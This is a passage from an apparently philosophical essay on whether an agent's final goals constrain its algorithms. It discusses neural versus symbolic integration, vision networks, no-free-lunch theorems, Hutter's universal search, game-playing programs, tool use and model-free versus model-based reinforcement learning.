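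Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this impressive but thought the claim to have outperformed Mathematica was greatly overstated. He first objected that differentiating a random function usually gives a long expression with a short integral, so the test mostly showed that the network was good at a peculiar class of problem. Lample and Charton's own results support him. A network trained only on problems made by differentiation solved 27.5% of those from the first source, even with 50 attempts at each, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. A network trained only on the first source solved 17.2% of the problems made by differentiation. Training on all three sources raised these figures to 94.3% and 99.7%, which suggests that the network's range depended heavily on what its examples covered. Shafiq and colleagues report a later analysis which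 found that up to 74% of the test expressions were very similar to training examples, differing only in a constant or a sign.

Another of Davis's objections matters more for the choice of algorithm. The network always gave an answer, but a small change to one of the test problems will almost certainly produce a function with no elementary integral, so any answer will be wrong. Mathematica would probably give up or run out of time. Davis argued that if a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would beat the network by an enormous margin on random complicated functions.

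Davis also pointed out how much the network depended on conventional software. One of his examples is the integral of sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x))). The expression looks complicated but always equals 1, so the integral is x. A symbolic system simplifies the expression first and then solves the integral easily. Charton told Davis that the network did no such simplification and would have failed.

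### Checking an answer and proving there is none

A program can catch wrong integrals by differentiating each proposed answer and comparing the result with the original function. Lample and Charton did this with a symbolic program. The comparison can be difficult because the program must recognise when two complicated expressions are equal. Richardson's theorem means that no program can always do this, but in practice it often works. An answer that passes is correct whether it came from Risch's method, a neural network or a guess.

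Checking by differentiation doesn't work for a claim that no elementary integral exists, because there is nothing to differentiate. A network could learn to output "none" for functions like exp(x²), and it might be right nearly every time, but its output would only be evidence. A million failed candidates wouldn't establish the claim either. That requires a proof, such as the argument about R.

A Gröbner basis falls between these cases. Transformers can now produce one directly for some systems, and Shafiq and colleagues report that a recent design has handled systems with 13 variables, compared with 5 for an earlier one. Checking that the output is a Gröbner basis of some system is easy, but checking that it is a basis of the original system is much harder, so the time saved in producing the answer may be lost in verifying it.

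Learned systems can produce proofs as well as answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The system learns by trial and error, using the results of Lean's checks as feedback. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and its developers published the method in 2025. The network that suggests the steps can be wrong, so the guarantee of correctness comes from Lean, which applies the same check whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

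General-purpose language models also do mathematics in ordinary prose. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad this way, and the competition's own graders checked its proofs. Prose is easier for people to read than Lean, but a reader has to find any mistakes. Shafiq and colleagues likewise point out that when language models integrate step by step, nothing automatically confirms that each step is valid. They add that Mathematica now includes language models throughout, though nobody has yet published research on how best to combine the two.

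Most of the research in the survey avoids the problem by using machine learning only for choices that can't affect correctness. One example is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an exact method for studying polynomial equations and inequalities by dividing space into cells. The user must choose an order for the variables. Often any order gives a correct result, but the amount of computation can vary greatly. For one pair of polynomials in x and y, one order produces 13 cells and the other 89. In such cases, a neural network that chooses a bad order wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong.

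Integration offers similar choices. Maple has 12 methods for finding an integral and normally tries them in a fixed order. A network that predicts which method suits a problem can save computation or lead to a shorter answer. In another project, a network chose which integration rule the symbolic program SymPy should apply next, and SymPy needed one-sixth as many steps. SymPy could detect when a rule did not apply, so a bad suggestion could not lead to a wrong integral.

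Exact mathematics therefore needs an exact procedure somewhere in the system, but that procedure can be a checker. A neural network can do nearly all the creative work, as long as the system accepts its results only after the checker verifies them.

### Why programmers don't write a rule for "cat"

Recognising a cat is a different kind of problem, because nobody can define a correct answer in terms of the input. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high reaches the computer as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The task is to tell which such lists of numbers come from pictures of cats.

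To write a program that recognises cats in images, a programmer might begin with pointed ears and whiskers. The program then needs a rule for "ear", and an ear may be in shadow, behind a cushion or facing away from the camera. Moving the cat slightly changes a large share of the pixel values, but the image still shows a cat. People recognise cats at a glance, but that ability doesn't give them a rule they can program.

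People can, however, provide examples. In the usual method, they label a large collection of photographs, and a neural network with random initial weights gives each photograph a probability of containing a cat. A weight is a number that controls how strongly one value in the network affects another. The training program measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labels and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process many times. The result is a kind of rule for recognizing cats, made up of millions of numbers that no programmer chose.

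This rules out the kind of guarantee that computer algebra offers. A proof that a program always recognises cats would require an exact definition of which lists of numbers count as cats, and no one has such a definition. Developers instead test the program on photographs it has not seen and report how often it agrees with people. The success rate may fall on photographs from a different sort of camera, much as the neural integrator's fell on problems from a different source.

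### How convolution reduces the cost

Vision programs learn because there is no rule for them to follow. But many learning programs are possible, and the early successes depended on choosing one that suited photographs.

The most general kind of layer in a neural network is fully connected, meaning every output depends on every input through a separate weight. If a layer takes in the photograph's 150,528 numbers and outputs equally many, it has 150,528 × 150,528 weights, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁰. At four bytes per weight, this one layer would take up about 90 gigabytes.

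A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across the picture. Suppose the grid is 3 by 3, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. At each position, the layer multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the results. If the pixels are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the total is 3. If all the pixels are equal, it is 0. This grid therefore detects vertical edges where dark meets light, anywhere in the picture.

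For a colour image, each detector needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. A layer with 64 detectors, or channels, has 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights, leaving out the small constants that many layers add. This is about 13 million times fewer than the fully connected layer has, even though the convolutional layer outputs more numbers, 64 for each pixel. The number of multiplications falls by a smaller factor, from about 23 billion to 87 million, because the convolutional layer uses each weight again at every position.

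A large enough fully connected layer could do anything a convolutional layer does, with most of its weights set to 0 and the rest repeating the same few values. But it would have to learn this arrangement from examples, and learn to recognize an ear in the top left corner separately from an ear in the bottom right. Convolution has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a useful pattern may appear anywhere. These assumptions suit photographs but would be unhelpful for a table of unrelated measurements, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is better than another on average over all possible problems.

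Researchers had been using convolutional networks to read handwritten characters since the late 1980s. The networks' breakthrough with ordinary photographs came in 2012, in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five guesses for 15.3% of new photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Far more labelled photographs and faster processors had made training on this scale practical.

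### Vision transformers

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that vision doesn't need convolution, though for several years after 2012 it would have been reasonable to conclude that it did. They cut each picture into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and gave the squares to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 squares. The transformer can relate any square to any other from the first layer, but it has to learn from examples which squares are neighbours.

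This design, the vision transformer, has much less built-in knowledge of pictures than a convolutional network. When researchers trained it on the 1.3 million photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained it beforehand on about 300 million photographs, it learned from the data the knowledge built into convolutional networks, and it overtook those networks. The larger model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the best convolutional results in their comparison.

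Changes in training also reduced the amount of data that vision transformers needed. Later in 2020, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained competitive vision transformers on the standard ImageNet collection alone. They showed the network many altered copies of each photograph and, for their best results, also trained it to match a convolutional network's predictions.

Developers now often start with a large transformer already trained on an enormous collection of images, and adapt it to their task. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, has up to 7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Convolutional networks are still in use, however. Meta also used DINOv3 to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with less computing power, and Samuel Smith and colleagues found in 2023 that convolutional networks could match vision transformers when both used similar, very large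 amounts of computation.

Convolution was therefore the most efficient way to get good results in vision when data and computing power were scarce, but vision never required it. It is still a good choice in some conditions. Vision transformers are also the same type of network as Lample and Charton's integrator, so the old division between neural networks for pictures and symbolic programs for formulas no longer describes which methods can do useful work on each task. The two tasks still differ in how anyone can know that an answer is right.

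### Three sources of restriction

These cases suggest that a task may exclude an algorithm for three reasons. The algorithm may be unable to provide the guarantee that the answer requires, it may need a definition that no one can supply, or it may need more data or computation than is available. Symbolic integration and cat recognition differ in all three respects, which makes the reasons easy to confuse, but some less familiar cases separate them.

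The same calculation can need a guarantee of correctness for one use but not for another. Particle physicists use long algebraic calculations to obtain squared amplitudes, which determine how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Shafiq and colleagues describe a transformer that predicts the result of the most computationally demanding step correctly 97% to 99% of the time, at up to 100 times the speed of the symbolic calculation. They say it is unclear how dangerous the remaining errors are for the wider physics experiments. A physicist might use the transformer to decide which of a thousand calculations to examine more closely, but could not cite its output as a derivation.

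Whether an exact definition exists depends on the task, not the subject area. Some problems in computer vision have one, such as working out the positions of two cameras from points that appear in both of their photographs. The geometry of perspective reduces this problem to a system of polynomial equations, and some vision programs solve such systems with methods based on Gröbner bases. One program can therefore use exact algebra to locate the camera and a learned network to identify the objects in the photograph.

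Limits on data and computation can restrict algorithms even when the task has an exact definition. To train a network to choose the order of variables in cylindrical algebraic decomposition, researchers need examples labeled with the best order. Finding that order means running the slow calculation once for every possible order, and the number of orders rises from 6 for three variables to 24 for four and 120 for five. According to Shafiq and colleagues, the datasets were too small for deep learning until 2024, when one group used a high-performance computer to label more than 20,000 problems. Earlier researchers mostly used simpler learning methods with features chosen by hand because built-in knowledge makes up for missing examples, which is also why vision researchers relied on convolution.

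Some early networks for this task also learned to favour one variable order because it was the best choice unusually often in the standard dataset. They did worse on a balanced set of problems. In 2023 two groups fixed this by swapping the names of the variables to create new examples. This took almost no computation, because the same swap turned the old right answers into the new ones. The networks then learned that the names don't matter, much as a vision transformer learns to recognise a cat on either side of a picture.

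The three restrictions differ in how permanent they are. More data and faster machines can remove a restriction that comes from limited data or computing power, as they did for vision transformers. They can also help a system find a proof, but they can't make an unproved answer count as one. Someone may find a missing definition, but learning from examples has worked so well for "cat" that few people are looking for one.

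None of these restrictions depends directly on what an agent ultimately wants, since the equation for R is the same whoever has to solve it. But a final goal can determine how much certainty the agent needs. An agent that wants only proved theorems can't settle for 99% accuracy, which is often good enough for an agent that wants paperclips. A final goal can also contain a concept that no one can define. If an agent wants there to be as many cats as possible and has to judge outcomes from pictures, it isn't given a count as the workshop agent is, so some part of it must recognise cats before its utility function can score an outcome. With present methods, that part would have to be learned.

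## Whether one general method can serve every task

An agent's goals need not restrict how it can think if a single general method can do every task well, or if the agent can change its method to suit the task. Algebra and vision favour different algorithms, and agents with different goals have different tasks to do. But these differences would restrict an agent only if it had to use one family of algorithms for everything and that family did some tasks poorly.

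### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, which seems to rule out a single general method. Here, a problem is a function that gives a value to each point in a finite space. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next point to examine, given the values at the points examined so far.

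A small example shows why this is true. Suppose a function assigns yes or no to each of three points, a, b and c. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. The table gives the number of points that each of two search orders must examine to find a yes.

| Values at a, b, c | Order a, b, c | Order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 3 |
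| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 3 | 1 |
| no, no, no | never | never |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take an average of 11/7, or about 1.57, examinations for the seven functions that have a yes, and so do the other four orders. Whichever point comes first, four of the functions have a yes there. Two more have their first yes at the second point and one has it at the third, so the total is always 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. Choosing the next point based on earlier answers doesn't help either. Of the four functions with a no at a, two have a yes at b and two have a yes at c, so b and c are equally good places to look next.

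The general theorem is that for any two algorithms A and B that never examine the same point twice,

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B), summed over all functions f.

Here m is the number of points examined, d is a particular sequence of m values, and P(d | f, m, A) is the probability that A finds that sequence when it searches f. Since both algorithms find every sequence equally often, any score that depends only on the sequence has the same average for both. If the aim is to find the highest value, an algorithm that always moves uphill does no better on average than one that always moves downhill. The theorem compares algorithms only by the number of points they examine, not by how long they take to choose those points.

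Similar theorems apply to learning from examples. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), every learning algorithm has a given level of error in the same number of possible situations as every other.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that a fully general AI is not feasible. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. They don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary software plays far better, and we call him good only because other people play worse.

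Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the human brain is general in the sense that, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that because their memory, time and attention are limited, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is surely true, but which problems people can handle matters more than how small the fraction is.

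### Why the theorem has little bearing on the real world

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every function the same weight, but in practice some functions are much more likely than others. Suppose a, b and c are three successive days, and the value for each day is whether a seed has sprouted by then. A yes is never followed by a no, so only four of the eight functions are possible. If the seed sprouts at all, a search that starts with the last day finds a yes on its first examination. A search that starts with the first day and goes in order takes 1, 2 or 3 examinations, depending on which day has the first yes, or 2 on average if the three cases are equally likely.

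McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that all algorithms are equal, as they are for the eight functions, over any set of functions in which shuffling the values among the points always produces another member of the set. The three functions with exactly one yes form such a set, and every search order takes 2 examinations on average. If the function with its yes at c is removed, the order a, b, c takes 1.5 on average and the order c, b, a takes 2.5. The equality holds only for sets that shuffling leaves unchanged, and McDermott reports that other researchers have shown that common types of problem do not form such sets. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

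McDermott also rejects the popular summary of the theorem, that each field needs its own algorithm. The theorem is about sets of functions that don't correspond to fields such as vehicle routing or bioinformatics. One algorithm could do better than random search on every problem anyone cares about and worse on functions nobody wants to search. He suggests that general-purpose algorithms are already specialised in this sense, because researchers have kept the ones that worked on real problems.

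In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe more precisely what real problems have in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, from which no algorithm can learn anything.

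Real data is usually much simpler, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favour simple patterns even in fields they were not designed for. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. The networks performed well even though their assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless or harmful for such data. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple solutions.

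They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences produced by arithmetic formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i produces a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained language models, whose weights were random, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance.

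Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects to the common practice of defending an algorithm just by showing that real-world problems are not all equally likely. He never claimed that they were, and the structure of the world might favour a different algorithm. The defence also needs evidence that the algorithm suits the problems people actually face. The experiments with tables and sequences supply some of that evidence, but it comes from experience of the world and not from logic alone.

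Agents with different goals can live in the same world and benefit from the same preference for simple patterns. A goal can still lead an agent to a problem with no structure. Suppose an agent wants to open a lock whose code was chosen at random, and a wrong guess rules out only that one code. Then no order of guesses is better than any other, whichever agent is guessing.

### An algorithm for every well-defined problem

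Another theorem seems to prove nearly the opposite of the no-free-lunch result. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm, M, that eventually solves any problem with a formal specification almost as fast as the best program for it. Let p be any program that provably meets the specification, and let t(x) be a proven limit on the time p takes for an input x. Then

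time of M on x ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The numbers c and d depend on p but not on x. As x grows, c matters less, and the time to calculate t(x) is often tiny compared with t(x). When it is, M is only about five times slower than a specialised program on large enough inputs, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

M does three things at once:

1. It uses 10% of its computing time to list all possible proofs in some formal system, from the shortest upwards. Whenever a proof shows that a program meets the specification within a certain time limit, M adds the program and the limit to a list.
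2. It uses another 10% to calculate what the limits on the list come to for the input x, and selects the program with the lowest.
3. It uses the remaining 80% to run the selected program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with the best program found so far. It stops when a program finishes.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process, which runs at 80% of full speed. Once M has selected a program with limit t, all the runs together take fewer than 4t steps, which at that speed take less time than 5t steps would at full speed. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies searching through proofs instead of programs as Hutter's main idea. A program may give a wrong answer, but M runs only programs that it has proved correct.

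Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about 2n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method whose steps grow in proportion to n^2.81. Nobody knows whether there is a method whose steps grow only in proportion to n² log n. If there is, and its correctness and speed can be proved, M will take at most five times as long on sufficiently large grids.

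However, c is roughly 40 · 2^(ℓ+1) · ℓ², where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest proof about p. Even for a very short proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, the factor 2^(ℓ+1) is about 2 × 10³⁰¹. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. The other number, d, grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and its time limit. If M kept its list of programs, it would need to do the work behind c only once for each problem, but in practice it could never finish that work.

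M also works only on tasks with an exact definition, so it can't help with one like recognising cats. Hutter suggests that a better way of finding proofs could reduce the constants, but this depends on knowing something about which proofs are likely to exist. Without such specialised knowledge, a general method has to do a vast amount of extra work.

### Chess, Go and poker

With realistic resources, a general method can perform worse than specialized ones. For decades, for example, the best programs for chess and Go used different algorithms from the best programs for poker.

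In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, so a program can run a tree search from it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does this with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but it could not play poker.

In poker, the best way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played other hands. If she bets only with strong cards, her opponents will learn to fold when she bets, and she will win very little with those cards. If she sometimes bluffs with weak cards, her opponents have to call more often, and she will win more when her cards are strong. A search that starts only from the cards she holds can't determine how often she should bluff.

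Poker programs use regret minimisation, which can be illustrated with rock, paper, scissors. A player's regret for an action is how much better that action would have done than the player's actual strategy. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player chooses rock against paper. She scores −1, while paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so her regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, she chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, which is 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

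Suppose her opponent then plays rock. Her new strategy scores −1/3 on average, so this round's regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. The totals become 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next probabilities are 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3. The algorithm ignores any total below zero. If both players continue this way, the probabilities may keep changing, but their averages over all rounds approach one third for each action, a mix that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea to every decision in a game such as poker.

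*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. The program starts with a small tree of possible continuations and uses regret minimisation to improve its strategy. It then adds the most relevant continuations to the tree and repeats. A neural network, trained mainly through self-play, estimates the value of positions at the edge of the tree for every hand that each player might hold. Chess becomes a special case in which each player has only one possible hand.

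Student of Games beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and the best existing program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is usually hidden. Schmid and colleagues claim only "strong performance" in chess and Go, and their program lost nearly every Go game to the strongest version of AlphaZero.

Those defeats only roughly measure how much playing strength Student of Games lost by being general, because the two programs also differed in their training. Schmid and colleagues proved that Student of Games approaches perfect play as computing power and the capacity of its network increase. The gap in Go therefore reflects lower efficiency, not a permanent limit on what the general method can do.

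Since then, research on general game players has partly moved to language models. In December 2024 Google DeepMind researchers described a language model trained on several board games, including chess, Connect Four and Hex. It reached grandmaster strength at chess when it searched ahead. In August 2025 Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models with no special chess training. OpenAI's o3 won, but the entrants played far worse than specialised programs, which still play the best chess.

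### How a general agent can use specialised tools

A general agent that is bad at chess can still win by running a chess program, which is the main reply to the argument that tasks restrict goals. The people who wrote the programs that beat Magnus Carlsen could not have beaten him themselves. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to show how limited human intelligence is, and they add that writing a program much better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. Their example is also evidence that an agent's own way of thinking doesn't limit how well it can do a task.

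A capable agent can get a suitable algorithm by running an existing program, writing a new one, or training a neural network, or it can pay someone else to do the work. In each case, the task limits which tools will work but doesn't limit the agent's final goal. A factory manager who uses a computer algebra system to design a spring doesn't start to want exact algebra for its own sake, and she can switch to a vision system to inspect the spring.

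Tools also let a language model overcome some of the limits of its design. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input and has trouble with even some simple problems that require repeating a procedure many times. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it writes a ten-line program instead, an ordinary computer can repeat the procedure a billion times.

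When a task is too hard to solve in general, an agent may be able to do an easier one instead. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether computational limits would keep AI weak, lists ways to do this. An agent can use a method that works only for the cases it meets, accept an approximate answer, or change its surroundings to make the problem easier. For example, the time needed to find the shortest route for a travelling salesman can grow exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. In a warehouse, a robot with poor vision can find its way using markers placed on the floor.

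A paperclip maximiser can use these substitutes, because its goal doesn't require the shortest delivery route or a robot that can see like a person. An agent whose final goal is to know the exact shortest route can't accept an approximation, and it may fail. It could still be very good at everything else that would help, such as obtaining faster computers.

### Tasks that ambitious goals share

Ambitious agents with different final goals are likely to need many of the same tools, because much of their work is the same. Suppose one agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to vaccinate every child in the world. Both need to buy steel, forecast demand, design machines, inspect products with cameras, write software and detect fraud. The first needs to know about wire bending and the second about immunology, but the rest of their tools can be almost identical.

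Even Bostrom's agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would need many of these tools. To calculate very many decimals, it would have to design chips, secure a supply of electricity, repair its machines and predict how people would respond to them.

Modest goals may have little in common. A program that only has to factor one polynomial needs algebra but not vision, while the reverse is true of a program that only has to label one photograph. If developers build the simplest possible system for each purpose, the two will probably use very different algorithms. So the link between purpose and algorithm is probably closest among narrow systems, and someone who has worked only with these could easily overestimate how far it extends to general agents.

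Even ambitious agents would not have exactly the same tools. An agent that wants proved theorems would put more effort into checking proofs than an agent that wants paperclips. Some goals also rule out useful tools. For example, an agent might want to make paperclips without using neural networks to design them. It could still use exact algebra, tree search and human designers, but it would probably be less effective than an unrestricted rival, by an amount that depends on how well those alternatives work.

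### General models that do many tasks and write programs

By 2025, one trained system could do mathematics, programming and work with images at a high level. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 model, without tools, answered 94.6% of the questions correctly on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model also scored 84.2% on a test of university-level questions that include diagrams, charts and photographs. The next month, OpenAI entered a system combining GPT-5 with an experimental model in the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the contest.

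The company selected and published these results itself, and they come from tests with definite answers. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that each type of task needs its own kind of mind. Goldblum and colleagues describe a long trend toward more general methods, in which researchers first replaced hand-designed methods for each field with different kinds of neural network, then replaced many of those with transformers.

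General models can also write specialised programs for a task instead of doing the task themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini language models to suggest changes to a program. Another program scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that, according to Google, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

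A more recent example is a program that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote to play the video game Doom, described in the forum essay *The Anti-Singularity*. The program uses rules designed for that game. The essay connects it with Jiayi Weng's proposal that people could use language models to write and improve a collection of rules for each new task, instead of looking for better general learning methods.

The essay then considers a more radical possibility, that there is no general intelligence to build. There may be no shortcut for predicting what some systems will do. Rule 30, for example, is a simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells, but the pattern it produces is so complex that there may be no faster way to find the result of a million steps than to carry out every one. Biology may be similar, because evolution produced organisms by accumulating whatever happened to work.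 If most important problems are like this, the essay suggests, the future will contain many narrow AIs that people tend like a garden, instead of one superintelligence.

Several commenters replied that a general AI could create and manage the narrow ones, and that GPT-5.4 had just done so for Doom. The author answered that this would be like a bureaucracy, with confused managers and conflicting goals, and would be less efficient than many simple agents trading with each other. This might be true if each narrow system had its own goal, but a program that factors polynomials or plays Doom by fixed rules has no goal that could conflict with its operator's. If biology does require endless trial and error, progress in it would be slow for every agent. That would be a reason to expect less from superintelligence, but not to expect it to have any particular goal.

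### Choosing and checking tools

Choosing the right tool is itself a task, so an agent that relies on tools still needs some general ability. It must recognise what kind of problem it has, find or write a program for it, and notice when its answers are wrong. If that ability worked only for certain final goals, the reply that appeals to tool use would fail.

One simple way to choose a method is cross-validation, which tests each candidate on examples it has not seen and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that makes the most errors. Over all possible problems, each beats the other equally often. No one would use anti-cross-validation, because people believe that in our world, methods that have worked on some examples tend to work on similar ones. An agent needs that belief, or an equivalent habit, whatever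 its goal is.

If the belief is correct, an agent can choose between models using surprisingly few examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that an agent could test 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples, keep the best, and be more than 99% sure that its error rate on new examples of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring the number of models roughly doubles the number of examples. The calculation ignores the computation needed to run all those models, which would be enormous. In practice, an agent would need enough general knowledge to narrow the candidates down to a few.

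Testing also requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which a program can score the results, and cross-validation needs examples with correct labels. An agent that can't recognise a wrong answer may trust a bad tool, such as a neural integrator that always produces a formula even when none exists. This seriously limits the tool-use reply, because many important tasks give slow or ambiguous feedback. A government that adopts a new way of teaching children to read may wait years for the results and then be unable to tell whether the new method caused them.

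This problem is extreme for some final goals. Suppose an agent wants to write a poem that people will love in a thousand years. It can't test its drafts on those readers, so it may never learn which of its methods for writing poems is best. But it can test its methods for predicting prices, proving theorems and preserving documents, which could help it fund its work and keep the poem from being lost. It could therefore be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and still have little idea whether the poem was any good.

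## What it costs to keep goals interchangeable

If an agent's world model, planner and utility function are separate parts, a designer can give it a new goal by replacing only the utility function. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that this flexibility is so inefficient that practical systems usually give some of it up. His argument applies only to orthogonality at runtime, the claim that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, the claim that people could build an advanced AI for any goal.

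His examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer specifies what the agent should achieve through the reward function, the rule that produces the reward.

### Learning with a world model

Suppose a robot fetches stock from a small warehouse. From the entrance it can turn into the left or the right aisle, and each aisle has two shelves. Each trip ends when the robot empties one shelf, and someone refills that shelf before the next trip.

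| Aisle | Shelf | Boxes of paperclips | Boxes of needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 10 | 0 |
| Left | B | 0 | 8 |
| Right | C | 6 | 3 |
| Right | D | 1 | 4 |

The robot doesn't know any of this at first. In model-based reinforcement learning, it proceeds in three steps:

1. It explores, and records what each action leads to. For example, turning left leads to shelves A and B, and shelf A holds ten boxes of paperclips. This record is its world model.
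2. It learns the reward function, or the designer supplies it. Here the reward is 1 for each box of paperclips.
3. Before each trip, it uses the world model to predict the result of every route, scores the results with the reward function and takes the best route. It turns left and empties shelf A, for a reward of 10.

If the designer changes the reward to 1 for each box of needles, the robot keeps everything it learned in the first step. It repeats the calculation with the new scores, and on its next trip it turns left and empties shelf B, for a reward of 8.

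### Learning without a world model

A model-free robot learns how good its actions are without learning what they lead to. One common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q for each action in each place, which estimates the total reward from that action until the end of the trip. After each action, the robot updates the number:

new Q = old Q + ½ × (reward received + highest Q at the next place − old Q).

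The ½ is a learning rate, which the designer chooses. Every Q starts at 0. On the robot's first trip to shelf A, turning left brings no reward and leads to an aisle where every Q is still 0, so Q for turning left stays at 0. Emptying shelf A brings a reward of 10, so its Q rises to 5. On the second trip, Q for turning left rises to 2.5 and Q for shelf A to 7.5, and on the third they rise to 5 and 8.75. With more trips, both approach 10. If the robot also tries the other routes often enough, all its Q values approach those in the middle column below.

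| Action | Q when paperclips bring reward | Q when needles bring reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 8 |
| Turn right | 6 | 4 |
| Empty shelf A | 10 | 0 |
| Empty shelf B | 0 | 8 |
| Empty shelf C | 6 | 3 |
| Empty shelf D | 1 | 4 |

The trained robot can choose without predicting anything. At the entrance it compares 10 with 6 and turns left. But if needles now bring the reward instead of paperclips, all six numbers are wrong, and the robot has no record it could use to correct them. Its 0 for shelf B means only that the shelf has no paperclips, and an empty shelf would also get a 0. The robot will go back to shelf A and earn nothing, perhaps many times, until its numbers fall and it tries something else.

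Q-learning works for either reward, so a designer can use the same training program to make a robot that fetches paperclips or one that fetches needles. In that sense the goal is interchangeable before training, but changing it afterwards means repeating much of the training.

### Why designers accept less flexible agents

The warehouse has only four routes, so planning is easy. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step and looks twenty steps ahead, it has 10²⁰ possible plans. Good planners avoid examining most of them, but they still have to search before every decision. A trained policy can choose an action with one short calculation.

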